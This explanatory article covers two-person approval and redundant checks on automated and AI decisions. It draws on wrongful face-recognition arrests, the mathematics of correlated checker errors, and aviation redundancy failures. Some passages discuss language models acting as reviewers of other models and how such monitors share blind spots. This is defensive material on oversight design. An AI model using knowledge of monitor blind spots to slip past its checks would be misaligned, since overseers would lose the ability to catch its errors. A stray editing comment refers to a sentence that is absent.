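# Two-person approval and redundant checks for AI decisions: how they work and what they cost

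## What a second check is and what it is meant to catch

A second check is a review, by another person or system, that must happen before a decision takes effect. Organisations relied on such checks long before they had AI. In banks, as Kayhan (2024) of Citigroup explains, one employee (the "maker") enters a payment and a different one (the "checker") approves it. Second checks now also apply to decisions that an AI system makes or proposes, such as whether to pay a benefit, recall a patient after a scan or treat someone as a suspect. The value of the extra check depends mostly on whether the two checks fail on different cases.

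### One face match, with no reviewer, one and two

When a detective has a blurred still from a shop camera, a face-recognition program can compare the face with a database of photographs and list the ones that resemble it most. The UK's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The name at the top of the list belongs only to the closest match the program found, and if the culprit has no photograph in the database, every name on the list is wrong.

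Without a check, a similarity score above a set threshold counts as a match and the consequence follows automatically. Noyes and Moreton, in *Written evidence (NTL0026)*, call these "lights out" systems and give border e-gates as an example. Police forces do not officially arrest people this way, but police in Fargo, North Dakota, came close to doing so. A neighbouring force's software matched a photo on a fake ID to Angela Lipps, a woman in Tennessee. Fargo detectives treated the match as grounds for arrest, so the involvement of a second department did not amount to a second check. Lipps spent four months in jail before bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, according to Biometric Update's *Fargo facial recognition saga sees police admit errors*.

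With one reviewer, a trained examiner compares the two faces and can reject the candidate. This is already a second check, because the program has made the first judgment.

The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2024) sets out a procedure in which an analyst runs the search and compares faces, a second analyst reviews any possible candidate, and a supervisor reviews it again before the name reaches the detective. The European Union's AI Act has a two-person rule for this kind of identification. In Britain, a trained operator assesses the match and an investigating officer then reviews it, according to the UK government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

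Detroit's history gives some idea of how much an extra reviewer helps. The city had no policy on face recognition when its police used the technology in the case of Robert Williams, whom they wrongly arrested, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit* from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group that took part in the lawsuit. By 2020, a directive (Detroit Police Department, 2020) required sign-off from a second examiner and a supervisor. Detroit police nevertheless arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in February 2023 for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. Either someone skipped a required review, or two examiners and a supervisor all approved a false match.

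The department blamed a later step, the photo lineup, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. Police had put Woodruff's picture in a lineup after the face search, and the carjacking victim picked it (Michigan Public, 2025). In a Florida lawsuit quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026), the ACLU has argued that a lineup is not a good further check, even though the witness, unlike the software, was at the scene. The program searches for faces that resemble the culprit's, so a false match will look like the culprit. Police then surround that photo with "fillers", pictures of people they know to be innocent, chosen because they look like the candidate rather than the culprit. A witness looking for the face closest to memory will therefore tend to pick the same person the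 program did, because that person resembles the culprit.

That argument's main weakness is its evidence on frequency. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* reports that the plaintiff, Robert Dillon, lived more than 300 miles from the scene, and that police got a warrant using a face match and one restaurant employee's lineup pick.

 

<!-- Correction: delete the sentence above that begins "I find no gap"; it is a drafting slip. -->

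Cases like Dillon's and Woodruff's became public because they ended in lawsuits. They show that the program and the witness can both be wrong in the same case, but not how often this happens.

Evidence of another kind would have cleared these people quickly. Police arrested Jalil Richardson over a stolen car in Jacksonville, but he lived 400 miles away, and his time cards recorded him at work during the sale. Time cards can be wrong, but their errors don't depend on whether two faces look alike. Detroit's current directive, part of the settlement in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), keeps the second examiner and the supervisor but forbids an arrest based only on a face match and a lineup. Detectives also need independent evidence, such as phone data or DNA.

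### The idea behind the terms

The four-eyes rule, or two-person approval, requires two people to approve a decision. Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* adds that the second person must be "independent and competent". Redundancy is the broader engineering term for having more than one component that can do a job, so that one failure does not cause the whole system to fail. Complementary systems are ones an organisation chooses because each catches errors the other misses. For example, a time card catches a lookalike who gets past a face examiner.

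Second checks are meant to keep a single failure from being enough to cause harm. Two examiners with the same training, looking at the same blurred image, are redundant but not very complementary. The poor image is a common cause, a single fault or condition that makes several redundant components fail together. Checks are independent here when a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. Giving the second check to a different person does not guarantee independence.

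A review after the decision is not a second check. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports, for example, that British police forces must audit 1% of their face-search records, and that 22 forces sent in no return or an incomplete one. Even a perfect audit could only find a wrongful arrest after it happened.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate abuse

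A second person can catch what the first overlooked, or make it harder for the first to do something forbidden. The second person can make abuse harder without spotting anything subtle, because a clerk who wants to steal must now recruit a partner, who may refuse or report the attempt. O'Reilly's *Risks and Controls in the Cash Disbursement Processes* describes how some companies require two signatures on cheques above a set sum to reduce both fraud and error. However, a design that works well for one purpose may not work well for the other.

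A check against deliberate misuse has quite different requirements from a check against mistakes. To stop a thief, the two approvals must come from separate accounts that no one person controls, and nothing should happen without both. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, presents dual authorization as a defence against insiders and suggests rotating the duty to reduce collusion. Whether the second person redoes the work matters much less for this purpose. A supervisor who only glances at the requester's name and the crime type on forty search requests still makes it risky for an officer to look up a former partner, but will catch almost no false matches.

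Catching mistakes takes a skilled reviewer with the original evidence, enough time and, ideally, no knowledge of the first answer. Two friends who work together could check each other's decisions well, but they could easily collude. A program can also act as the second check, but it protects against abuse only if the person it checks cannot alter it or switch it off.

Detroit's procedure requires an examiner to fill in a form before any search, recording who wants it and for which crime, and to reject requests that fall outside the policy. This step guards mainly against misuse, while the second face comparison, which comes later, guards against misidentification.

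NIST also warns about dual authorization where safety requires an immediate response. One way to address this is to require two people to start an action but only one to stop it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly says in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that operators should have authority to halt a whole system without fear of reprisal.

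Shared incentives can make a check ineffective even when nobody conspires. Australia's "Robodebt" system, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many, working under targets that rewarded volume, processed them without proper review. A second reviewer with the same targets would probably have added little protection.

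### Missed errors and false stops

A missed error is a wrong decision that a check lets through, as when an examiner confirms an innocent man as the suspect. A false stop is a correct decision that a check blocks or sends back, as when the examiner rejects a photograph of the actual robber.

Richardson was held for 86 days because the error was missed, and he told reporters that he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children as a result. The ACLU has identified at least 15 people whom US police arrested after bad face matches since 2019. There is probably no comparable list of false stops, because a correct match that a checker rejects usually leaves no trace. The robber may then rob someone else, who never learns about the rejected match.

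British police faced this trade-off in 2024. Tests had found that the national database's algorithm returned more false matches for some demographic groups, so police raised the similarity threshold. This reduced both false and successful matches. Less than a month later, police chiefs lowered the threshold again after users complained, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Like a higher threshold, a second reviewer with a veto tends to reduce missed errors and increase false stops.

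### Checking in sequence and in parallel

Reviewers can check a decision in sequence, where the second sees the first's result and confirms or challenges it, or in parallel, where each judges the case without knowing the other's answer. The EDPS associates sequential review with accountability and careful reflection, and parallel review with less bias from the first judgment.

Detroit and the UK both check face matches in sequence. The second examiner receives a candidate whom a colleague has already put forward, and disagreeing means telling that colleague so. Because the first examiner passes on only positive results, the second can remove a false match but cannot recover a true one that the first rejected.

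Parallel checking can catch both kinds of slip, but it requires two full reviews of every case. When the two checks give different results, the case needs arbitration, which is a further review that settles it. Local rules may also send other cases to arbitration. The EDPS checklist includes a documented tie-breaker for settling disagreements.

Blinding has limits. Detroit now runs its lineups "double-blind", so the officer showing the photographs does not know which one is the suspect and cannot drop hints. This removes one common cause of error, but a witness can still pick an innocent person who looks like the culprit.

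### Four pairings

The traditional arrangement uses two people. They may have the same training and manager, and they may see the same poor evidence. Each may also try less hard because the other is there, which psychologists call social loafing.

**Pairing a person with an AI** is attractive because they have different strengths. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking other evidence. The EDPS reports that an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. We can't tell from that rate alone whether the system is excellent or the officers are inattentive. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that the habit can form when disagreeing with the system takes more justification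 than agreeing. Reviewers may also misunderstand what they are reviewing. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, reports in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced British investigators did not realise they had to corroborate a face match through further enquiries.

Two programs can do the same job, with their outputs compared automatically. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program to the same specification, and a voting step picks the answer. Programs do not get tired or defer to each other, but a mistake in the specification affects all of them.

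**Two language models** are the newest pairing, with one reviewing what the other has written or proposes to do. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Chatbots run on such models, which can also write code and operate other software. Models from different companies often learn from much of the same public text, so a mistake common in that text can appear in both the answer and the review.

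## How much a second check can catch

How much a second check catches depends on the rule for combining the two checkers' verdicts and on how often both miss the same case. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that an AI system proposes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are harmful. Each checker misses 10% of the harmful decisions and wrongly stops 5% of the 9,900 sound ones. A checker working alone would therefore miss 10 harmful decisions and wrongly stop 495 sound ones. Because harmful decisions are rare, even this fairly good checker is wrong about most of the decisions it stops, with only 90 of the 585 being harmful.

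### Turning two verdicts into one decision

Under two-person approval, a decision goes ahead only if both checkers approve it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 decisions are harmful, and each checker misses 10% of the harmful decisions and wrongly stops 5% of the sound ones. One checker alone would miss 10 harmful decisions and wrongly stop 495 sound ones. If the checkers are independent, both miss a harmful decision 1% of the time, so one gets through instead of 10. Both approve a sound decision with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so the pair wrongly stops about 965. The second checker therefore catches nine more harmful decisions and adds about 470 false stops, or about 52 for each extra catch.

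The opposite rule stops a decision only if both checkers object. False stops drop to about 25, since two people rarely both object to a sound decision. But a harmful decision goes through if either checker misses it, so missed errors rise to 19, nearly twice as many as with one checker. Adding a reviewer under this rule makes the check worse at preventing harm, which is easy to overlook if the procedure only specifies "two reviewers".

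Economists have studied the same trade-off in how companies choose projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* compares "polyarchies", where any one of several people can accept a project, with "hierarchies", where a project needs approval at each level. When the people are equally good judges, polyarchies accept more of the bad projects and hierarchies reject more of the good ones.

A majority vote among three independent checkers misses fewer harmful decisions and makes fewer false stops than a single checker. The vote misses a harmful decision when at least two of the three checkers miss it, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. Over 10,000 cases, this system produces 2.8 missed errors and about 72 false stops on average, but all three people have to read every case.

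Arbitration can get the same result as a majority vote of three checkers with less reading. Two checkers judge every case in parallel, and a third, the arbiter, reads only the cases on which they disagree, about 960 instead of 10,000. The results match if the arbiter has the same error rates and judges independently, because a third vote matters only when the first two differ.

Real arbiters are often more experienced than the first two checkers and may see their verdicts, so the equivalence is only a guide. Even an arbiter who never errs leaves one missed error and 25 false stops, because the arbiter never sees the cases on which the first two checkers agreed and were wrong. The only way to recover those cases is for local rules to also send some agreed cases to arbitration.

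### When both checkers miss the same case

All of these figures assume independence. To drop that assumption, score each checker 1 for missing a given harmful decision and 0 for catching it. If both have miss rate p, each score has mean p and variance p(1−p). The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both miss, minus p². Their correlation, r, is that covariance divided by p(1−p). Rearranging gives the joint miss rate:

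P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1−p)

If each checker misses 10% of harmful decisions (p = 0.1) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (r = 0.5), the probability that both miss the same harmful decision is 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055. That is 5.5 in every 100 harmful decisions, compared with one in 100 if their misses were independent. Once the first checker has missed a harmful decision, the second misses it too with probability p + r(1−p), which is 55% instead of 10%.

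The formula also applies to false stops. If the correlation on sound decisions is also 0.5, both checkers wrongly object to about 2.6% of them. At least one objects to 5% + 5% − 2.6%, or roughly 7.4%, which comes to about 730 false stops.

| Rule | Missed errors, independent | False stops, independent | Missed errors, r = 0.5 | False stops, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10 | 495 | 10 | 495 |
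| Two, either can stop | 1 | 965 | 5.5 | 730 |
| Two, both must object | 19 | 25 | 14.5 | 260 |
| Majority of three | 2.8 | 72 | 8.8 | 424 |
| Two, with a faultless arbiter | 1 | 25 | 5.5 | 260 |

The majority figures for correlated checkers need an extra assumption, because r fixes how often any two of them miss together but not how often all three do. The table uses one from *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of voting among repeated answers from the same language model. It assumes that each case has its own miss probability, drawn from a beta distribution, and that the checkers miss independently at that rate. Here all three miss 3.85% of harmful decisions, and at least two miss 3 × 5.5% − 2 × 3.85% = 8.8%. The assumption seems reasonable because, in that study, it predicted majority accuracy to within 1.7 percentage points for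 one model answering school mathematics problems, while the independence formula was off by about 3.

When checkers' errors are correlated, the first three multi-checker rules perform more like a single checker. Majority voting loses most of its benefit, with three correlated checkers missing 8.8 harmful decisions where one would miss 10.

When either checker can stop a decision, the second catches an additional (1−r)·p(1−p) of the harmful decisions, where p is the share each checker catches alone and r is the correlation between their results. At r = 0.5, the second checker catches 4.5 more harmful decisions and adds 235 false stops, compared with nine and 470 at r = 0. In both cases it adds about 52 false stops per additional catch and has to read every decision.

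Correlated errors also reduce disagreement. Independent checkers would disagree on about 960 of the 10,000 cases, and checkers with r = 0.5 on about 480. A fall in disputes may only mean that the reviewers have started making the same mistakes, which a manager might misread as improvement.

### Why separate work does not make errors independent

Keeping checkers apart is not enough to make them independent, as Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Their paper is about N-version programming, but very little of the argument is specific to software.

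They imagine the whole population of programs that teams might write for a task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. This is a measure of how difficult the input is. Now pick two programs at random, from teams that never spoke to each other. On any particular input the two fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows in advance which input will arrive, so the probability that matters is an average over all of them:

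P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var[θ(X)]

Here E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The first term on the right is what the result would be if the programs failed independently. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult (apart from inputs that never arrive). When one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

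In the running example, suppose that no checker ever misses 80 of the 100 harmful decisions, and that the other 20 are so unclear that each checker has a 50% chance of missing them. On average, each checker still misses 10, and both miss five, a quarter of the unclear ones, even though they decide independently. The variance in the chance of a miss across decisions is 0.04, and dividing it by p(1−p) gives a correlation of 0.44. A correlation close to the r = 0.5 used above can therefore arise without copying or a shared manager if a minority of cases are hard for everyone.

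Variation in difficulty sometimes matters less than this. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the condition is chosen at random, both land tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% if the coins were independent. The effect is large when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs, a pattern one would expect from good checkers.

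Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a small example in which every possible program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, and all failures fall on the remaining 1%. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two randomly chosen programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, and the second would remove nearly all of the first one's failures. They actually fail together 0.37% of the time, so the second removes only about a third.

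With majority voting, the same effect increases the number of programs needed. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical distributions, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest inputs cause 10% of programs to fail. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, whereas the formula that assumes independent failures gives five.

These are averages over all the programs that might have been written. A particular pair could do better or worse, and in practice nobody can observe θ(x) for a new task, because that would take a large number of separately made programs. The theory therefore gives no estimate for a given pair of checkers, but it does mean that anyone who multiplies two error rates together has to justify doing so. Knight and Leveson's later experiment with 27 separately written programs found the excess of joint failures that the theory predicts.

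### Choosing checkers who struggle with different cases

The argument so far draws both checkers from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if an organisation deliberately makes them differently, for example with different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the variance becomes a covariance:

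P(both miss) = E[θA(X)]·E[θB(X)] + Cov(θA(X), θB(X))

A covariance can be negative, unlike a variance. This happens when the cases that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the pair then misses fewer cases than it would if A and B missed cases independently.

The two checkers with 20 hard cases each may not find the same cases hard. Each case that is hard for both adds 0.25 joint misses on average. The pair therefore misses five harmful decisions if the lists are identical, one if they share four cases, and none if they share no cases. One miss is also what independence predicts. Each checker's own accuracy is the same in all three situations. The same arithmetic applies to the time card in the face-recognition cases.

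In theory, two checkers can miss the same errors less often than they would if their misses were independent, but it's much harder to show that a real pair does. Littlewood and colleagues report one data set with a negative correlation, but it came from a rather contrived experiment with deliberately inserted errors, and they saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. It seems safer to claim only that two methods of equal average quality but different difficulty functions should, on average, leave fewer joint misses than two checkers made the same way, even if their errors remain positively correlated.

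Equal quality matters. Suppose the second checker misses 60% of the first one's 20 hard cases and 80% of the remaining 80. It differs from the first checker, and it does better on the first one's hard cases than on the rest. But the pair would miss six harmful decisions, while two checkers of the first kind would miss five. An organisation that replaces a competent second reviewer with an unusual one needs to know how well the new one does on the cases that the first reviewer finds hard.

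The advice also depends on how the checkers' results are combined. Littlewood and colleagues explain that when any one of several checkers can stop a decision, it is best, other things being equal, to spread the available methods evenly among them. For example, if five checkers are made by three methods, two of A, two of B and one of C is better than three of A and one each of B and C. Littlewood and Miller found no comparably simple rule for a two-out-of-three vote. In some examples, the majority is wrong more often when the three checkers are made by different methods than when all three are made by the same one, even though every checker has the same average failure rate. One reason is that the vote fails whenever two checkers are wrong on the same case, and spreading the mistakes around can create more such cases.

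### Measuring the overlap with planted errors

Since independence can't be assumed, someone has to measure it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a measure for a maker and a checker, such as one AI that writes software and another that reviews it. The coincident-failure ratio is the rate at which flaws actually escape the pair, divided by the rate that independence would predict:

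ratio = escape rate ÷ (maker's flaw rate × checker's miss rate on planted flaws)

A ratio of 1 indicates independence. Above 1, the two tend to fail together, and below 1 they do better than independent.

The planted flaws keep the two parts of the denominator separate. They have to come from a source other than the maker, so that they show how good the checker is in general. In the example, 100 of the AI's 10,000 decisions are harmful, so its flaw rate is 1%. Suppose the organisation also writes 1,000 harmful decisions, mixes them with sound ones in the checker's queue, and finds that the checker misses 100, or 10%. If the checker's misses were independent of the AI's errors, 0.1% of the AI's decisions, or 10, would be harmful and get through. If a careful audit finds 30, the ratio is 3. Dividing the checker's 30% miss rate on the AI's errors by its 10% miss rate on the planted ones gives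 the same ratio.

Planted cases can also measure how much two checkers' misses overlap, by having both check the same cases separately and counting the errors both miss. This takes many cases. If each checker misses 10% of 100 planted errors and their misses are independent, the expected number of joint misses is one, but two or more would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 planted errors, the expected number is 10 if the misses are independent and 55 if their correlation is 0.5, a difference that is hard to mistake for chance.

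If two checkers each have a miss rate of p and their misses have a correlation of r, dividing their joint miss rate by p² gives a ratio of 1 + r(1−p)/p. At r = 0.5, this ratio is 5.5 when each misses 10% and 50.5 when each misses 1%. A pair that rarely misses anything can therefore have a high ratio, so comparing ratios makes little sense without also comparing miss rates.

The planted errors must also resemble real ones. If they are cruder than the AI's own mistakes, the checker will catch nearly all of them, and the ratio will come out above 1 even if the checker and the AI share no blind spots. Ghanem recommends reporting the ratio separately for each type of flaw, with a margin of error, and measuring it again whenever either model changes. The proposal is sensible, but Ghanem did not test it, so how well it works in practice is unknown.

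When r is calculated from verdicts, harmful and sound cases need to be kept separate. In the example, two independent checkers each object to 90% of harmful decisions and 5% of sound ones. Across all 10,000 cases, their objections have a correlation of about 0.13 because both checkers are good at telling harmful decisions from sound ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes this problem in repeated verdicts from language models. In the pooled data, the verdicts of two models that reason by default seemed much more correlated than those of the other models, but the difference disappeared once the calculation separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

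### What a larger panel adds

If two checkers make too many of the same mistakes, an organisation might add more checkers. The usual measure of what they contribute is the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent voters whose average would be as steady as the actual panel's.

Take n voters with the same miss rate p, where every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average score is the sum of n variances, each p(1−p), and n(n−1) covariances, each r·p(1−p), all divided by n²:

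Var(average) = p(1−p)·[1 + (n−1)r] ÷ n

For m independent voters, the variance would be p(1−p)/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n ÷ [1 + (n−1)r]

At a correlation of r = 0.5, two voters are worth 1.33 independent ones, three are worth 1.5 and nine are worth 1.8. However large the number of voters, n, becomes, m never exceeds 1/r, which is 2 here. Only a lower correlation can raise that limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to a panel of nine language models and found that they were worth about two independent voters.

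The formula assumes that all pairs are equally correlated, and it describes how much the average verdict varies, not how often the panel is wrong. It can't replace the table above for a panel where any member can stop a decision. Adding a member to such a panel can reduce missed errors and never increases them, but it leads to more false stops.

For the error rate itself, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved a related limit. In their model each voter's verdict depends on a hidden score, made up of one part common to all voters and one part unique to each. With a correlation s between the hidden scores and an individual error rate ε, an unlimited number of voters still errs at the rate

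Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) ÷ √s)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For voters who are each wrong 10% of the time, with s = 0.5, the floor is about 3.5%, even with the best possible method of combining their votes. (The s here is not the same as r, which measures correlation between the errors themselves.)

Adding voters to a simple majority vote can eventually raise its error rate. Eckhardt and Lee point out that extra voters make a wrong result more likely on any case that more than half of possible checkers would get wrong. If each checker has a 60% chance of missing a particular harmful decision, a majority of three misses it 64.8% of the time, and a very large panel almost always does. Extra voters help on easier cases, so the total error rate can fall at first and then rise. In one of their constructed examples, the best panel has seven members.

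## What aircraft redundancy does and how it has failed

Aircraft designers have relied on redundancy for decades, and accident investigators have published detailed accounts of its failures. These accounts show how components that look separate can still fail together.

### The one-in-a-billion target

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such failure should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. This target applies to each type of catastrophic system failure separately, so the total probability allowed for the whole aircraft is higher.

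The figure dates from Concorde in the 1960s, when British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one per ten million hours for all system failures combined. Checking the total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion hours. These were rough guesses, but the FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record.

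Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA counts any group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. By that standard, two face examiners looking at the same blurred photograph would count as one check.

Nobody can confirm a one-in-a-billion failure rate by testing alone. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would take about 114 years, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

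Redundancy may offer a way around this if the redundant programs fail independently. In another example from the paper, three programs vote on each output, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong on any run. A tester can measure that rate, since a million runs at one per second take less than 12 days. If the programs fail independently, at least two are wrong about three times in a trillion runs, so the system fails about once in 90 million hours. But if all three always fail on the same inputs, the system is no better than one program and fails about once every 280 hours.

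Testing can't settle which of these is closer to the truth. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. That is about a thousand times as often as they would fail together if their failures were independent, but Butler and Finelli point out that a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. They accept independence as a reasonable assumption for physical faults in computers with separate housings and power supplies, but not for design mistakes, which come from human reasoning.

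### How the Boeing 777 compares its computers

The Boeing 777 uses dissimilar redundancy, meaning that its redundant components have different designs, so that one design fault does not disable them all. The pilots' controls produce electrical signals, and computers work out how far to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail.

According to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal, sensors measure the positions of the pilots' controls and of the actuators, the devices that move the control surfaces. Electronic units turn these positions into numbers and send them over three data links to three flight computers. The computers share one design, and each contains three "lanes" that perform the same calculation using different sets of microprocessors and separate power supplies. If a lane fails, the computer shuts it down and continues normally with the other two. The computers then send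 commands back to the electronic units, which convert them into signals for the actuators.

Because the three computers share a design, a fault in one type of processor could disable one lane in each computer at once. Each would still have two lanes that use other types of processor.

Any system with several channels needs a rule for combining their outputs into one command, and a common choice is to take the middle value. If three channels command angles of 2.0, 2.1 and 9.0 degrees, the middle value is 2.1, while the average is about 4.4, which would move the control surface much too far. As long as only one channel is faulty, the middle value stays within the range of the two good ones. A monitor can compare each channel with the middle value and disconnect any that stays too far from it for too long.

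The monitor has to tolerate small differences, since healthy channels may read their sensors at slightly different moments. If the limits are too narrow, it disconnects good channels, and if they are too wide, it leaves a bad one connected for longer. Once only two channels remain, the monitor can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which channel is wrong.

Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009), a study of how regulators use redundancy, traces this kind of voting to 1956, when the mathematician John von Neumann proposed giving several identical machines the same data and accepting the majority's answer. It also describes a 777 that suddenly pitched upwards after leaving Perth, Australia, in 2005. An accelerometer had failed, and although it had a backup, the designers had assumed that a failed unit would always give zero volts. This one gave a high voltage, which the computer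 mishandled. Using different processors offers little protection when they all receive the same bad data.

### Accidents with a common cause

United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, had three hydraulic systems for moving its control surfaces. Each had backup pumps, with power sources of different designs. When the tail engine exploded in July 1989, fragments cut all three systems. The lines ran through the same part of the fuselage, as Norman notes in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). The crew gained some control by varying the power of the wing engines and saved some of the people on board.

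Engineers had considered a triple hydraulic failure and dismissed it because, according to Downer, they argued that "any knowledgeable, experienced person" would conclude that it would not happen. The FAA still lets manufacturers exclude a failure with this argument, in almost the same words, and forbids them to use probabilities in making that judgement. It also asks them to check each zone of the aircraft for systems that sit close together, and to study events such as fires that could damage several systems at once. This is probably the better protection, because it doesn't depend on someone first thinking of the particular combination of failures.

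Seven years before the DC-10 accident, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The engines restarted after the aircraft descended out of the ash cloud. The industry had considered a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. Confidence in the engines' redundancy had made pilots less willing to believe their instruments, which weakened another safeguard.

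Maintenance can also cause otherwise separate components to fail together. After several engines failed on a Lockheed L-1011, investigators found that the same staff had serviced all three engines and had refitted the oil lines on each without the seals that prevent leaks. Downer reports that airlines flying twin-engine aircraft over wide oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. This rule makes it less likely that one person's misunderstanding will disable both engines.

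Voting can make things worse when a majority of the inputs share a fault. In November 2008, XL Airways Germany Flight 888T, an Airbus A320, crashed off the French coast near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. A few days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. Water entered two of the three sensors and froze in flight, leaving both stuck at nearly the same angle. Because their readings matched, the computers rejected the third sensor, which was working. When the pilots then tested the aircraft's protection against flying too slowly at low altitude, it did not activate.

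Two frozen sensors had the opposite effect on Lufthansa Flight 1829, an Airbus A321, in November 2014, when the protection reacted to a false danger instead of missing a real one. The sensors' readings suggested that the aircraft was about to stall, so the computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent. If sensors failed independently, two of them would very rarely stick at the same wrong angle, but ice can affect both at once, which makes this much more likely.

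The Boeing 737 MAX also had more than one angle-of-attack sensor, but a function that could push the nose down originally used only one at a time. False readings from a single sensor triggered the function repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had counted on pilots to recognise the problem and respond quickly. The redesigned system compares two sensors and switches the function off if they disagree. Comparing two sensors doesn't reveal which one is wrong, but that is acceptable here because the aircraft can fly without the function. The FAA now says that manufacturers may in some cases count on the crew to limit the effects of a failure, but not as a substitute for sound system design.

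### A backup with the same software

On 28 August 2023, the system that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control shut down, and so did its backup. The UK's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), appointed an independent panel to investigate. The resulting *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris.

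The software had to find the points where the route entered and left UK airspace. It found the entry point and then searched for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. Two candidates did not appear there, so it moved on to Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it.

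The primary system disconnected itself to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too, all within about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. The separation protected them against a power cut or a broken machine, which was the backup's main purpose, but not against a programming error. A European rocket, Ariane 5, had failed in much the same way in 1996. Its guidance computer and an identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because of a number too large for them to handle.

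NATS, the air traffic company, had specified that the software must cope with duplicate codes, but the supplier missed this requirement. The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans before one contained the combination that exposed the mistake. That record was therefore very little evidence of whether the two systems would fail together.

Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the system typically handled about 800 in a busy hour. Recovery took hours, partly because the rejected plan stayed at the front of the queue and shut the system down again each time engineers reconnected it. The CAA review found no safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure, but it affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. Both systems had rejected a sound plan, so the shutdown was a false stop.

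NATS uses different software in the backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but told the panel that cost was the main obstacle to doing so for this system. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the design should not have given the backup a plan that had just stopped the primary. Preventing this would probably have cost far less than writing a second program. NATS still defended the decision to shut down, because the software could not determine whether one plan or many were corrupt.

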